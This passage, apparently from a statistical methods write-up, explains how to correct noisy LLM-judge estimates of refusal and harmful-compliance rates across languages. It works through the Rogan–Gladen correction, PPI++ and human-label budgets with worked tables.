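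The effect of a judge's errors on those rates follows from a standard identity, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. If p is the true refusal rate, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and the false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

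true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose that a model has the same refusal rate in English and Hindi, but the judge is worse at reading Hindi.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 8% |
| Observed refusal rate | 5.70% | 12.35% |
| Corrected, error rates measured separately | 5% | 5% |
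| Corrected, error rates pooled across languages | 1.3% | 8.7% |

Based on the observed rates, the model appears to refuse Hindi speakers more than twice as often as speakers of the other language. Pooling the human labels gives a false-positive rate of 4.5% for both languages, and correcting with that rate widens the gap slightly, from 6.7 to 7.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that an evaluator can reuse one set of human labels for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

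### How many human labels

Separate corrections require many human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the judge's error rates for a film dataset from three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction and a way to allocate human labels that narrows it.

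A further method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

corrected rate = human rate on the labelled subset + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled subset)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the simple correction from evalstats. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Suppose the judge labels 5,000 independent Hindi responses, and people label a random 200.

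| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.4 |
| Simple correction (λ = 1) | ±3.9 |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ (λ about 0.4) | ±2.5 |

Two of the corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge, because most of the Hindi responses this judge marks as refusals are not refusals. Even with PPI++, the margin of error is half the refusal rate. An evaluator testing 20 languages would need 4,000 human labels to reach this precision in each.

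When refusals are very rare, people can check every response that the judge flags. *HealMed* (2026) reports refusal rates for open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses from each model in each language. GPT-5.4 refused about 2 of its 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused about 16, including 8 in Zulu and 6 in Swahili. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would add about 36 false refusals per model, which is enough to hide these differences, but people could read all the flagged responses and remove the false refusals. Reading only flagged responses would not find refusals that the judge missed.

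The risk is greater for harmful compliance than for refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges across their 21 models, and the judges' estimates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One of the researchers labelled 50 disagreements by hand and agreed with one judge 47 times and with the other 41 times. These counts add up to 88, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, unless the comparison treated refusals and safe answers as the same.

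### A hidden group made by the judge

Judge errors can also create a spurious group. If a judge wrongly labels 8% of answers as refusals, and the errors are independent, the apparent refusal rate rises for every prompt. If it misreads all the answers to 8% of the prompts, perhaps because those answers begin with a disclaimer, a mixture model will find a group with a refusal rate near 100%. The group would still appear with more answers from the same prompts, or with new prompts that lead to the same disclaimer. But a person who read a few of the responses would see that the language model had answered the questions.
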